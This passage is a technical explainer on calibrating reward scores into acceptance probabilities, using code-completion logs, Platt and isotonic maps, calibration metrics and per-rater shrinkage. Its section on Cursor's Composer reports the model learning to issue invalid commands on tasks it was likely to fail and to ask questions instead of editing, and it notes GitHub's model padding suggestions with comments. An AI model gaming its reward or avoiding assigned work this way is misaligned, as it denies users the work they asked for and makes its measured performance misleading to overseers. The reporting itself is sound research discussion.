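Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes the size of a suggestion into account. Mozannar and colleagues had shown why size matters. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one at every possible point, and used a model that predicts acceptance to choose among the fragments. When the prompt already contained at least the first line of the solution, the chosen fragment fell within the first fifth of the remaining code for over 60 of the problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token. A short fragment contains less that could be wrong, so people are more likely to accept it, but it also saves them less work. The bias towards short fragments may partly come from the short suggestions in the training data.

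### Suggestions that nobody saw

Logs contain decisions only about suggestions that appeared on screen. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that at JetBrains, another maker of code editors, 31% of requests to the language model lead to a visible suggestion. Programmers accept 31% of those suggestions, so about one request in ten ends in an acceptance.

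This becomes a problem when a company trains a new filter on logs collected while an old filter was running. Suppose the old filter hides suggestions whose predicted chance of acceptance is below 25%, and it wrongly predicts 10% for a kind that programmers would accept 40% of the time. The editor never shows these suggestions, so the logs contain nothing to correct the mistake. The logs correct the opposite mistake, because the editor shows the bad suggestions and programmers reject them.

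JetBrains switches its existing filters off to collect training data without this bias. That makes the product noticeably worse for affected users, so the company can't do it often and the filter's training set stays small. A less disruptive alternative is to show a random 5% of the suggestions that the filter would hide and count each of those decisions twenty times in training. This works because the chance of each suggestion entering the data is known, which is also why a developer can correct for a rebalanced sample.

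With filters, too, a higher acceptance rate can go with less useful output. In randomised tests at JetBrains, filters raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of all code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%, though with only about 100 people in each group, this fall could be due to chance. In a larger test, with about 1,750 people in each group, the researchers added a second model that decides whether to request a suggestion at all. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, and the share of code from suggestions fell by 2.4%. The researchers had set this model to block about 20% of requests, but the number of generated suggestions fell by only 13.8%, because people who saw fewer suggestions created more occasions for new ones. Logs from before such a change can't show how people will respond to it.

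### What a recorded decision means

Even when a suggestion is visible, the log may misrepresent what the programmer thought of it. Mozannar and colleagues counted a suggestion as rejected if the programmer kept typing, whether or not they had read it. They also point out that a rejected suggestion can still be useful, such as by giving the programmer an idea.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft, counts suggestions that programmers dismissed separately from those they ignored. In one test, the editor no longer repeated suggestions that programmers had ignored, and dismissals per user fell by 22% although the language model was unchanged. So part of the rejection rate came from how the editor presented suggestions. The Copilot team trains the editing model on pass-or-fail judgments by another language model and uses programmers'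 decisions to test the result. This avoids some of the noise in the logs but reintroduces the gap between a labeller's standard and the user's.

An acceptance is ambiguous too. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) looked at cases in which students typed out a suggestion by hand instead of pressing Tab to accept it. In 53 of 71 cases, they changed the code immediately afterwards. A log that only records key presses could count such a case as a rejection, even though the student used the suggestion, or as acceptance of code the student didn't want unchanged.

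Users also don't keep many of the suggestions they accept. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, participants kept 39% of the accepted lines of code in their first task and 58% in a later one. If the 39% rate applied to whole suggestions, a suggestion with a 60% acceptance probability would have a 23% chance of being accepted and kept. It would meet a 25% threshold for acceptance but not for lasting use.

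According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It then added a measure of how many accepted characters programmers keep. The later Microsoft report gives this measure at 30 seconds and 5 minutes after acceptance. Five minutes is long enough to catch a suggestion that someone accepts to read properly and then deletes, but not a mistake discovered the next day. Rewarding length can also encourage padding. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning made suggestions too long and filled them with comments, until the company added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

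Cursor met a related problem when it extended its method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported that edits by a model trained this way were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code. At first, however, they discarded every case in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer received no negative reward in those cases, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Counting those cases as failures solved the problem.

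Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell sharply until the researchers changed the reward. For Tab, a reward of zero for showing nothing is reasonable because the programmer can keep typing. A user who asks for a finished task loses more when the model does nothing, and a log of accepted and rejected edits does not record that loss.

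## Mapping a score to an acceptance probability

Few developers have logs as large as those of a popular code editor, and most reward models learn only from preference pairs. A developer can keep such a model, ask people to accept or reject a few hundred to a few thousand responses, and use these labels to fit a function g that maps the model's score to an acceptance probability.

The reward model then gives two probabilities: σ(r_A − r_B), the chance that a person prefers A to B, and g(r_A), the chance that a person accepts A. Preference pairs are enough to fit and check the first, but the second requires acceptance labels. Under the Rasch model, for example, g(r) = σ(r − δ), and comparisons provide no information about the standard δ.

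A single function g can convert scores to acceptance probabilities for all prompts only if the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in each prompt's scores has already been fixed. For example, a reward model might score every answer to a tax question 2 points above its log-odds of acceptance and every limerick 2 points below. A tax answer that scores 0 then has a 12% chance of acceptance, and a limerick that scores 0 has an 88% chance. If half of the responses that score 0 are tax answers and half are limericks, people accept 50% of them, and the best g gives 50% for both. This is correct on average but wrong by 38 percentage points for each response. Collecting more labels would only make the 50% estimate more precise. The developer has to fix the constants during training, for example with grades or rejections, or let g depend on the prompt as well as the score.

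### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest of the usual maps. It divides every score by a positive number T, the temperature:

p = σ(r / T).

With T = 2, a score of 3 gives 82% instead of 95%. Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too spread out or too close together, but it always maps a score of 0 to 50%. This is correct for score differences, since two responses with equal scores should be equally likely to be preferred, but it is usually wrong for acceptance, because pairwise training doesn't ensure that people accept half of the responses that score 0.

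John Platt proposed a map with two adjustable numbers in 1999, for a type of classifier whose outputs were not probabilities:

p = σ(a·r + b).

Here a stretches or shrinks the scores and b shifts them. Temperature scaling is the special case a = 1/T and b = 0, and the Rasch model is the case a = 1 and b = −δ. If people accept 20% of the responses that score 0 and 80% of those that score 4, the log-odds are −1.39 and 1.39, so a is 0.69 and b is −1.39. The acceptance probability is then 50% at a score of 2 and 94% at a score of 6.

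A developer fits either map by running a logistic regression on the acceptance labels, with the score as the only input. Adding a constant to every score changes the fitted b but not the predictions, so Platt scaling can correct for one unknown constant shared by a whole dataset, but not for a different constant for each prompt.

### Isotonic regression

Both maps assume that acceptance follows a logistic curve, which need not be true. If programmers ignore one suggestion in ten without reading it, acceptance never rises above 90%, but σ(a·r + b) approaches 100% as the score grows. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of acceptance. With y_i = 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one, it looks for the values g(r_i) that minimise

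Σ (y_i − g(r_i))²,

subject to g never decreasing as the score rises.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds these values exactly. It starts with each response's label as its value. Wherever a value is higher than the next, the algorithm pools the two and gives both their average, and it repeats this until no value is higher than the next.

Take ten responses in rising order of score, with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The first violation is at the third and fourth responses, where a 1 comes before a 0. Pooling gives both 0.5. The next is at the sixth and seventh, which also become 0.5. The fifth response still has the value 1, higher than the 0.5 that now follows it, so it joins them, and the three labels 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67. No violations remain. The table compares the result with Platt scaling, assuming that the scores are 1 to 10:

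| Score | Accepted | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0% | 15% |
| 2 | No | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | Yes | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | No | 50% | 46% |
| 5 | Yes | 67% | 59% |
| 6 | Yes | 67% | 71% |
| 7 | No | 67% | 80% |
| 8 | Yes | 100% | 87% |
| 9 | Yes | 100% | 92% |
| 10 | Yes | 100% | 95% |

The isotonic values add up to 6, the number of accepted responses, because pooling replaces labels with their average. The Platt values also add up to 6, because fitting b makes the totals match. Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so raising the last response's score from 10 to 100 would leave the isotonic values unchanged, but it would change the Platt values.

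### False certainty at the ends

The isotonic map assigns 100% to the top three responses because people accepted all three. If the true acceptance rate were 80%, people would still accept all three about half the time. Whenever people accept the highest-scoring response in the sample, the map assigns 100% to it and to anything that scores higher. Likewise, if they reject the lowest-scoring response, the map assigns 0% to it and to anything that scores lower.

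Venn–Abers prediction, a refinement of isotonic regression, shows this uncertainty. It fits the map twice for each new response, once as if people had accepted it and once as if they had rejected it. For a new response that scores 11, the first fit gives 100%. The second pools the new rejection with the three acceptances below it and gives 75%. A standard formula combines the two into 80%, which is also the acceptance rate the top block would have after adding one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection. For a response that scores 0, the two fits give 33% and 0%, which combine into 25%.

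There is evidence that the problem matters in practice, though not from reward models. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) applied several maps to 21 kinds of classifier on tabular data. Isotonic regression slightly raised the average logistic loss but lowered the average squared error by 3.7%. False certainty would produce this pattern, because the logistic loss on one confident mistake has no upper limit, while the squared error can't exceed 1. Venn–Abers prediction cut the logistic loss by 14% on average, and Platt scaling cut it by 10%. However, Platt scaling improved it in only half the cases, and some of the strongest classifiers mostly got worse with any map.

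That deterioration may have occurred partly because fitting the maps left each classifier with fewer training examples. A developer who trains a reward model on preference pairs doesn't face this trade-off, because the model doesn't train on acceptance labels.

### How many labels each map needs

Temperature scaling estimates one number and Platt scaling two, so a few hundred labels can be enough. In the example with ten responses, a is 0.53 with a standard error of 0.34, which is too uncertain to show that acceptance rises with the score. With 200 responses spread over the same range, the standard error would be 0.08.

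Isotonic regression estimates the height of each step separately. If 200 labels fall into ten steps of 20, a step near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Reducing this to 3.5 points takes 2,000 labels. But with more labels, isotonic regression can approach any rising curve, whereas the errors of Platt scaling level off if the true curve isn't logistic.

The labels also have to come from responses like those the developer will later score. The share of accepted responses has to be the same in both sets, because rebalancing the labels shifts the predictions, as Rho and Lee warned.

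### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of responses that people accepted:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accepted share in bin b − average prediction in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of responses in bin b and n the total. Suppose 60 responses have an average prediction of 90% and people accept 75% of them, while another 40 have an average prediction of 30% and people accept 35%. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

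The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared error of the individual predictions:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

The two measures can disagree about which map is better. In the next table, people accept half of the responses 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time:

| Predictions for the two halves | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
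| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.150 |
| 99% and 10% | 14.5 points | 0.174 |

The first map is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between responses. The third is over-confident, but it has a better Brier score than the first because it separates good responses from bad ones. Calibration measures can favour predictions that don't separate them. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's results, a classifier that ignored its input and always predicted the overall frequency had the best average rank of the 21 classifiers on a measure closely related to ECE. Predicting 50% for both the tax answers and the limericks above likewise gives an ECE of zero.

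ECE also depends on the choice of bins and on chance. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, so wide bins hide them. Narrow bins hold fewer responses, so sampling noise alone produces gaps between predicted and observed acceptance rates. If 1,000 responses fall into ten equal bins and people accept about 80% in each, even a perfectly calibrated map will show an ECE of about 3 percentage points.

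### Fitting and testing on different responses

A flexible map performs far better on the labels it was fitted to than on new ones. The isotonic map for the ten responses has a Brier score of 0.12 on those responses. To test it on new ones, we can leave out each response in turn, refit the map to the other nine, and predict the missing label using the value halfway between those of its neighbours (or the nearest value at either end). Without the seventh response, for instance, the map gives 100% to every response from the fifth upwards, including the seventh, which a person rejected.

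The Brier score over all ten predictions is then 0.32. Ignoring the reward scores and predicting the average acceptance rate of the other nine responses gives a slightly better Brier score of 0.30. So ten labels are too few for isotonic regression, which isn't apparent from the Brier score of 0.12.

A developer therefore needs separate data for training the reward model, fitting the map and testing the result. When labels are scarce, cross-fitting makes better use of them. The developer divides the labelled responses into, say, five parts and predicts each part with a map fitted to the other four. Responses to the same prompt should stay in the same part because they share that prompt's constant, and splitting them would make the map look more reliable on new prompts than it is.

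### Are preference probabilities calibrated?

Most calibration tests of reward models concern choices between responses, for which data are plentiful. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes a pitfall in these tests. If one always uses the model's probability for the response that the annotator chose, every outcome is a success, so only predictions of 100% count as calibrated. Suppose a model gives one response in each pair a 75% chance, and annotators choose that response in 75 of 100 pairs. The model is perfectly calibrated. But its probability for the chosen response is 25% in the other 25 pairs, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 75 = 37.5 points. The ECE is correctly zero if one instead uses the probability of the higher-scoring response and counts how often annotators choose it.

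In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models listed on the leaderboard of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They left out one category of the benchmark, in which several responses can be correct. In the other categories, each prompt has one correct response and three others. They used the multinomial logit formula without an outside option to turn the four scores into the probability that each response is the correct one. (The paper's appendix omits the formula's exponentials, which would allow negative probabilities.) They then pooled the probabilities from all prompts, sorted them into ten equal-width bins and calculated the ECE.

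Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, with a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and the overall leaderboard score. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that answers in the first two categories can be partly right, so a model's confidence can vary with their quality, while a small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong.

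However, some of the correlation may follow from how ECE is calculated. Suppose each prompt has four responses, one of them correct, and a reward model's scores are so far apart that it gives one response nearly 100% and the other three nearly 0%. If the top-scored response is wrong for 20% of prompts, the predictions near 100%, a quarter of the total, are 20 points too high. The predictions near 0% are 6.7 points too low, because 6.7% of those responses are correct. The ECE is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 6.7 = 10 points, half the error rate, so ranking very confident models by ECE is the same as ranking them by accuracy.

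At the other extreme, dividing a model's scores by a very large temperature gives every response a probability of 25%. The ECE falls to zero because one response in four is correct, while the accuracy doesn't change. Fitting a temperature for each model on separate prompts would show how much of its ECE comes only from the scale of its scores. Thies and colleagues leave correction methods to future work.

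In their other experiments, on rankings of films and political parties, training a separate classifier for each pair of items and then applying Platt scaling gave the best-calibrated pairwise predictions. Calibration became poor when the researchers converted these probabilities into one score per item.

### Recalibrating to find out how clear the choices are

Even without acceptance labels, a map from predicted to observed preferences can be useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how many labels an expert must check to tell whether an annotator is working carefully. The number depends on how clear the choices are. If careful people prefer one response 60% of the time, a careful annotator and an expert agree on 52% of such pairs, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. If careful people prefer one response 90% of the time, the two agree on 82%.

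The researchers needed realistic preference probabilities for this, but the available preference models were over-confident, so they corrected the predictions with histogram binning. They sorted pairs by predicted probability, divided them into 30 bins with equal numbers of pairs, and replaced the predictions in each bin with the observed frequency. They fitted the bins on half of the data. Unlike isotonic regression, this method fixes the groups in advance, and the observed frequency can fall by chance from one bin to the next.

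Most pairs in three of the four datasets were nearly even choices. For those datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions. Over-confident probabilities would have made the choices look clearer than they are and the number of labels to check look smaller.

### Learning from users' reactions

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model using people's follow-up messages in real chatbot conversations instead of preference pairs. A language model sorted each message into one of five levels. The researchers dropped the neutral level, which left about 186,000 responses labelled 1 (explicit rejection), 2 (correction of an error), 3 (positive engagement, such as a relevant further question) or 4 (explicit satisfaction).

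The reward model predicts the probabilities that the reaction will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The score is the expected level, which equals 1 plus the sum of these three probabilities. Because the levels mean the same thing in every conversation, the score has no arbitrary constant for each prompt.

Peng and colleagues still used pairs to test calibration. They took the difference between two responses' scores on RM-Bench, fitted σ(a·difference + b) on half of the pairs and measured the ECE on the other half. It was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. If the test half has around a thousand pairs, sampling noise alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 2.76%. The differences can also be used to set doubtful cases aside. When they kept only the half of the pairs with differences above 0.2, accuracy rose to 87%.

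This ECE measures the calibration of the model's predictions about which of two responses is better, not about whether a user will be satisfied. The probability of a positive reaction, meaning one above level 2, is a closer measure of acceptance, but the combined score doesn't fully determine it. For example, if the probabilities of a reaction above levels 1, 2 and 3 are 90%, 60% and 10%, the score is 2.6 and the chance of a positive reaction is 60%. Probabilities of 70%, 50% and 40% give the same score, but a 50% chance of a positive reaction.

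A second test did concern single responses. The researchers took 948 responses from conversations held back from training, labelled each as accepted or rejected based on the user's reaction, and measured how often the model scored an accepted response above a rejected one from any conversation. It did so considerably more often than Bradley–Terry reward models. This supports the claim that its scores are comparable across prompts, but its training labels came from the same method of reading reactions, which gave it an advantage over the other models. The test measures only ranking, so it doesn't show whether predicted acceptance rates match actual ones.

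The labels also leave out most users. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A probability learned from the other 18% applies only to users who express an opinion, and dissatisfied users seem far more likely to do so than satisfied ones.

Some reactions are also a poor guide to quality. Users sometimes complained when the chatbot had rightly refused a harmful request. The researchers corrected only 572 such labels, but this raised the share of test cases in which the smaller of their two models preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%.

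### Calibrating a cheap judge with a few trusted labels

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested isotonic calibration for single responses on a large scale in order to compare whole policies. A cheap language model, the judge, scores every response, and a more expensive and trusted source labels a small share. An isotonic map fitted to the labelled responses then converts all the judge's scores to the trusted scale. The trusted labels can be fractions as well as zeros and ones, since isotonic regression only averages them.

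The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies: a base model, a copy of it with a different random seed, a larger model, the base model with different instructions, and one told to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5, about 16 times as expensive, supplied quality scores that the researchers treated as the truth. They varied the share of trusted labels from 5% to 100% and repeated each setting 50 times. These are the averages over all settings, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

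| Method | Typical error in a policy's average quality | Pairs of policies ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | 0.083 | 90.9% |
| Isotonic map | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Isotonic map that also uses response length | 0.026 | 94.4% |

The isotonic map removed nearly three quarters of the error in the estimated levels (excluding the unhelpful policy) but hardly changed the ranking of policies. It can change the ranking only by changing the policies' averages. Suppose all of one policy's responses score 5, and another's score 2 and 9 equally often. The second policy has the higher average score, but if the map turns 2, 5 and 9 into 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the first has the higher average after mapping.

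With trusted labels for 5% of the base model's responses, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly at one fourteenth of the cost of labelling every response. If a judge's score costs 1 unit and a trusted label costs 16, labelling about 25,000 responses costs 400,000 units. Scoring them all with the judge and buying 250 trusted labels costs 29,000.

A map fitted to so few labels is uncertain. With 1,000 responses and 5% of them labelled, about 90% of the variance in the final estimate came from the map. The 95% intervals that treated the fitted map as exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. The researchers raised this to roughly 95% by refitting the map on many random resamples of the data. They also corrected each estimate by the map's average error on labelled responses held out from fitting.

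The map fitted on the base model also worked for three of the other four policies, but it overestimated the unhelpful policy's quality by 0.31. To catch such failures, Landesberg and Narayan recommend buying 50 to 200 trusted labels for every new policy and testing whether the map's average error is zero. Buying 200 labels for each of the other four policies would reduce the saving from fourteenfold to a little under tenfold.

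In a separate experiment on preference pairs, the estimated win rate depended heavily on the composition of the labelled sample. One side won about 51% of the test pairs. Fitting the map to a sample in which that side won only 30% of pairs made the estimate 14 points too low, and fitting it to one in which that side won 70% made it 14 points too high.

These results have two limits for predicting acceptance. The trusted labels came from another language model, so the map predicts GPT-5's ratings rather than people's decisions. The method also requires only that the average error be zero, so a map could overestimate half of a policy's responses by 0.2 and underestimate the rest by 0.2, which would give the right average quality but make it a poor filter for single responses. The researchers suggest also checking the average error in each of ten score bands, which would catch such mistakes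 only if they vary with the score.

### Removing length bias

The map in the last row of the table addresses judges' common tendency to reward long answers regardless of quality. It combines the judge's score and the response's length into one number, then applies isotonic regression to that number. It can therefore place a long answer below a short one that the judge scored lower. An isotonic map of the score alone can never reverse the judge's ranking of two responses.

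Some researchers also use "reward calibration" to mean removing the effect of length from the scores, which is different from mapping scores to probabilities. Suppose a reward model adds 0.25 points for every 100 words, whatever their quality. After the correction, a 600-word answer that scored 3.0 drops to 1.5, and a 200-word answer that scored 2.5 drops to 2.0. This reverses their order, which may improve the ranking, but the corrected scores are still not probabilities.

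Conversely, a map can be calibrated and still favour long answers. If people accept 60% of the long answers that score 3 and 80% of the short ones, and the sample contains equal numbers of each, the map gives 70% to both. A developer correcting both problems should remove the effect of length first, because any change to the scores makes an earlier map out of date.

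## Calibrating separately for each cohort

A single map from scores to acceptance probabilities averages over people as well as prompts. Suppose half of a coding assistant's users are beginners and half are experts. Beginners accept 80% of the suggestions that score 2, and experts accept 40%. A map fitted to everyone's labels gives 60% for that score, which is right on average but 20 percentage points too low for beginners and too high for experts. A developer who shows every suggestion with a predicted acceptance probability of at least 50% would show experts the suggestions that score 2, even though experts reject 60% of them.

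A test on all users together would not reveal this, because the expected calibration error is zero. Separate predictions for each cohort would lower the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20, but a developer would have to try them to find that out. The calibration map has to use both the cohort and the score.

### Calibration within groups and multicalibration

A map is calibrated within a group if its predictions match the observed frequencies in that group. For example, experts should accept 70% of the suggestions that the map gives a 70% chance of being accepted by experts. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated, to within a small error α, on every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap.

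Overlap matters because predictions can be right for several broad groups and wrong for all their combinations. Suppose these are the acceptance rates at one score:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 80% | 40% |
| Experts | 40% | 80% |

If the four combinations are equally common, a prediction of 60% is calibrated for beginners, for experts, for code and for prose, but it is wrong by 20 points for every combination. Calibration checks detect this error only if the collection of cohorts includes the combinations.

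In outline, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly looks for a group and a prediction level where the average error exceeds α, then shifts those predictions. For the coding assistant, it would raise the beginners' 60% to 80% and lower the experts' 60% to 40%. Each correction reduces the average squared error by 0.2² × 0.5 = 0.02, so the two together lower the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20. The corrections must eventually end because the squared error can't fall below zero. Since each correction reduces that error, multicalibration need not make predictions less accurate overall.

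The number of labels depends much more on the size of the groups than on how many there are. A simple version of the researchers' bound is proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α⁶γ⁶),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 triples this bound, while halving the smallest group multiplies it by 64. (They also prove a better bound.)

Groups can consist of prompts instead of people. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to properties of a response, such as whether it contains a hallucination, and gives medical questions as an example of a group. Suppose the groups were tax questions and requests for limericks, and people accepted 12% of the tax answers and 88% of the limericks. A multicalibrated map could not give both groups an acceptance probability of 50%.

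### One line for each rater

The most detailed version of the idea treats every person as a separate cohort. This requires many judgments from each person, which few datasets contain. PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), is an exception. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated 68,371 responses, about 46 per person. They moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded its position from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a response good. They caution that such ratings are less comparable between people than choices are, so a 70 from one person may mean the same as a 50 from another.

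Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for these differences after the reward model has finished training. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It predicts the rating that person j gives to a response with reward score r as

α_j · r + β_j.

The offset β_j is the rating that the person gives to a response with a reward of zero, and the slope α_j is how much their rating rises for each additional point of reward. If a generous rater has an offset of 70 and a slope of 5, a response with a reward of 1 gets a predicted rating of 75. For a stricter rater with an offset of 45 and a slope of 15, the prediction is 60.

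Fitting a separate line to each person's ratings gives unreliable results when there are only a few of them. PEBS therefore moves each person's offset and slope part of the way towards the population average, which statisticians call shrinkage. The final estimate is

ω · (person's own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (population average), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between people, and V is the sampling variance of this person's own estimate. If people differ a lot, or if someone has given many ratings, ω is close to 1 and the shrunken estimate stays near the person's own. "Empirical Bayes" means that τ² is estimated from the data. Sampling noise makes the fitted values vary more than the true ones, so Raj subtracts the average V from the variance of the fitted values.

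On PRISM, the estimated τ² for the offset is 115.7, so offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points across people. The noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. If we centre the reward scores on each person's average, V for the offset is 23.5²/n after n ratings, and the weight ω is about n/(n + 4.8). This weight is 0.51 after five ratings and 0.81 after 20.

### What PEBS improved

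The reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Raj fine-tuned on pooled PRISM preferences, with the centring penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues. For the 1,394 people with at least six ratings, Raj fitted each method to four fifths of a person's ratings, predicted the remaining fifth, and rotated the parts:

| Method | Typical error in a predicted rating | Change from one line for everyone |
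|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| Separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Fitting a separate line for each cohort, with shrinkage, reduces error by 8.58% (95% interval 7.59% to 9.42%) compared with fitting a single line to everyone's ratings. The reduction is statistically solid but modest, at 2.2 points on a 100-point scale, and leaves an error of 23 points. Most of the gain comes from the separate lines, and shrinkage adds 0.4 points.

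Most of the gain also depends little on the reward model. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and Raj found that this part of the gain appears even after randomly shuffling the reward scores, because it comes from learning whether a person tends to give high or low ratings. Only the slopes, which added about one percentage point, depend on the scores being informative about quality.

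The result also depends on how one splits the ratings between fitting and testing. A random split can put ratings from one conversation in both sets, so the fitted line may reflect a person's mood or the topic of that day. When Raj held out whole conversations, the reduction fell to 5.88%. On the same test, P-GenRM, a method that assigns people to learned prototypes, achieved a reduction of 8.13%, though it needs more computation per prediction. Fitting on each person's earlier ratings and testing on later ones gave 7.55%.

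For a new user, PEBS starts from the population line. It does worse than that line at around three ratings and better once the person has given about five. With the correct variances, shrinkage can't do worse on average, so the method probably estimates V poorly from so few ratings. Even in the full data, it made predictions worse for 28.1% of people.

The method also worked on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, with a 9.66% reduction. In tests with three reward models on both datasets, all six results were positive. The reduction was only 1.21% on OASST2, where messages were grouped by author, and 0.47% on MultiPref, where the labels are graded preferences on a five-point scale. A formula for forecasting the gain had predicted 18% on MultiPref, though it was accurate to 0.2 percentage points on four sets of continuous ratings. The formula assumes normally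 distributed ratings, which a five-point scale doesn't provide.

In another test, Raj treated the five rubric attributes of HelpSteer2 as if they were five raters. The error on coherence fell by 42% with a reward model based on Phi-3 but rose by 171% with one based on Llama 3. This is weak evidence about cohorts, because attributes are not people, but it shows that the procedure can fail badly when the underlying scores hardly vary, as was the case with the Llama model.

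### From ratings to acceptance

PEBS calibrates ratings. A predicted rating of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of acceptance, and two people who both rate a response 70 may disagree about whether it is good enough to use.

With yes-or-no labels, a developer would replace each line with a logistic curve, σ(a_j · r + b_j). This is Platt scaling with a separate slope and offset for each cohort, both shrunk towards the population's values. A label with acceptance probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the noise is no longer constant and the simple formula for ω becomes an approximation. One would normally fit all the curves together instead. Shrinkage also becomes necessary, because if a cohort has accepted everything so far, fitting its curve separately gives an infinite offset, for the same reason that scores grow without bound when one response wins every comparison. Yes-or-no labels also carry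 less information than ratings on a 100-point scale, so calibrating for groups will often be more practical than calibrating for individuals.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure closer to acceptance. It counts a user as satisfied with a response if they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. A language model first predicts the rating from notes on the user's past ratings. One correction then shifts the user's predicted ratings so that their average matches the user's past average. Another keeps the order of the predictions but gives them the same distribution as the user's past ratings. If a user was satisfied with 70% of earlier responses, this second correction marks roughly the top 70% of new ones as satisfactory.

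Calibrating separately for each cohort removes a mismatch between the model's scale and the user's, but assumes that the new responses are as good as the old ones. Even if the assistant improved, the predicted share of satisfied users would stay at 70%. On 6,474 responses to 90 users, the corrected predictions correlated at 0.36 with the users' real ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best judge without information about the user and 0.33 for a simple method that looks up the same user's past ratings.

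### A cohort with twenty labels

Shrinkage is easiest to see for a single acceptance rate. Suppose a new cohort has labelled 20 responses with about the same score and accepted 18 of them, or 90%. The population accepts 60% of such responses. Suppose also that true acceptance rates differ between cohorts with a variance of 0.01, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The sampling variance of a rate based on 20 labels is 0.6 × 0.4/20 = 0.012. The weight on the cohort's own rate is then

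0.01 / (0.01 + 0.012) = 0.45,

and the estimate is 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.74. The estimate approaches the cohort's own rate as labels accumulate:

| Labels | Accepted | Weight on the cohort's own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.29 | 69% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.45 | 74% |
| 100 | 90 | 0.81 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.98 | 89% |

The result is the same as adding 24 imaginary labels, 60% of them acceptances, to the cohort's real ones.

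The sampling variance here uses the population's rate of 60%. Using the cohort's own rate would give a variance of 0.9 × 0.1/20 = 0.0045, a weight of 0.69 and an estimate of 81%. For a cohort that accepted all 20 responses, the variance would be zero and the estimate 100%, so there would be no shrinkage in the case where it is most useful.

The between-cohort variance is harder to estimate. Raj estimated it from 1,394 people. With ten cohorts of 20 labels each, the standard error of the estimated variance would be about 0.010, as large as the variance itself. A developer with so few cohorts would do better to try several values of the variance and compare the logistic loss of each on held-out labels.

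### When cohorts disagree about the order

A separate increasing map for each cohort can express that experts have higher standards than beginners. It can't express that they like different responses. Suppose a reward model gives a short answer a score of 2 and a detailed answer a score of 1:

| | Short answer (score 2) | Detailed answer (score 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by experts | 80% | 50% |
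| Accepted by beginners | 40% | 70% |

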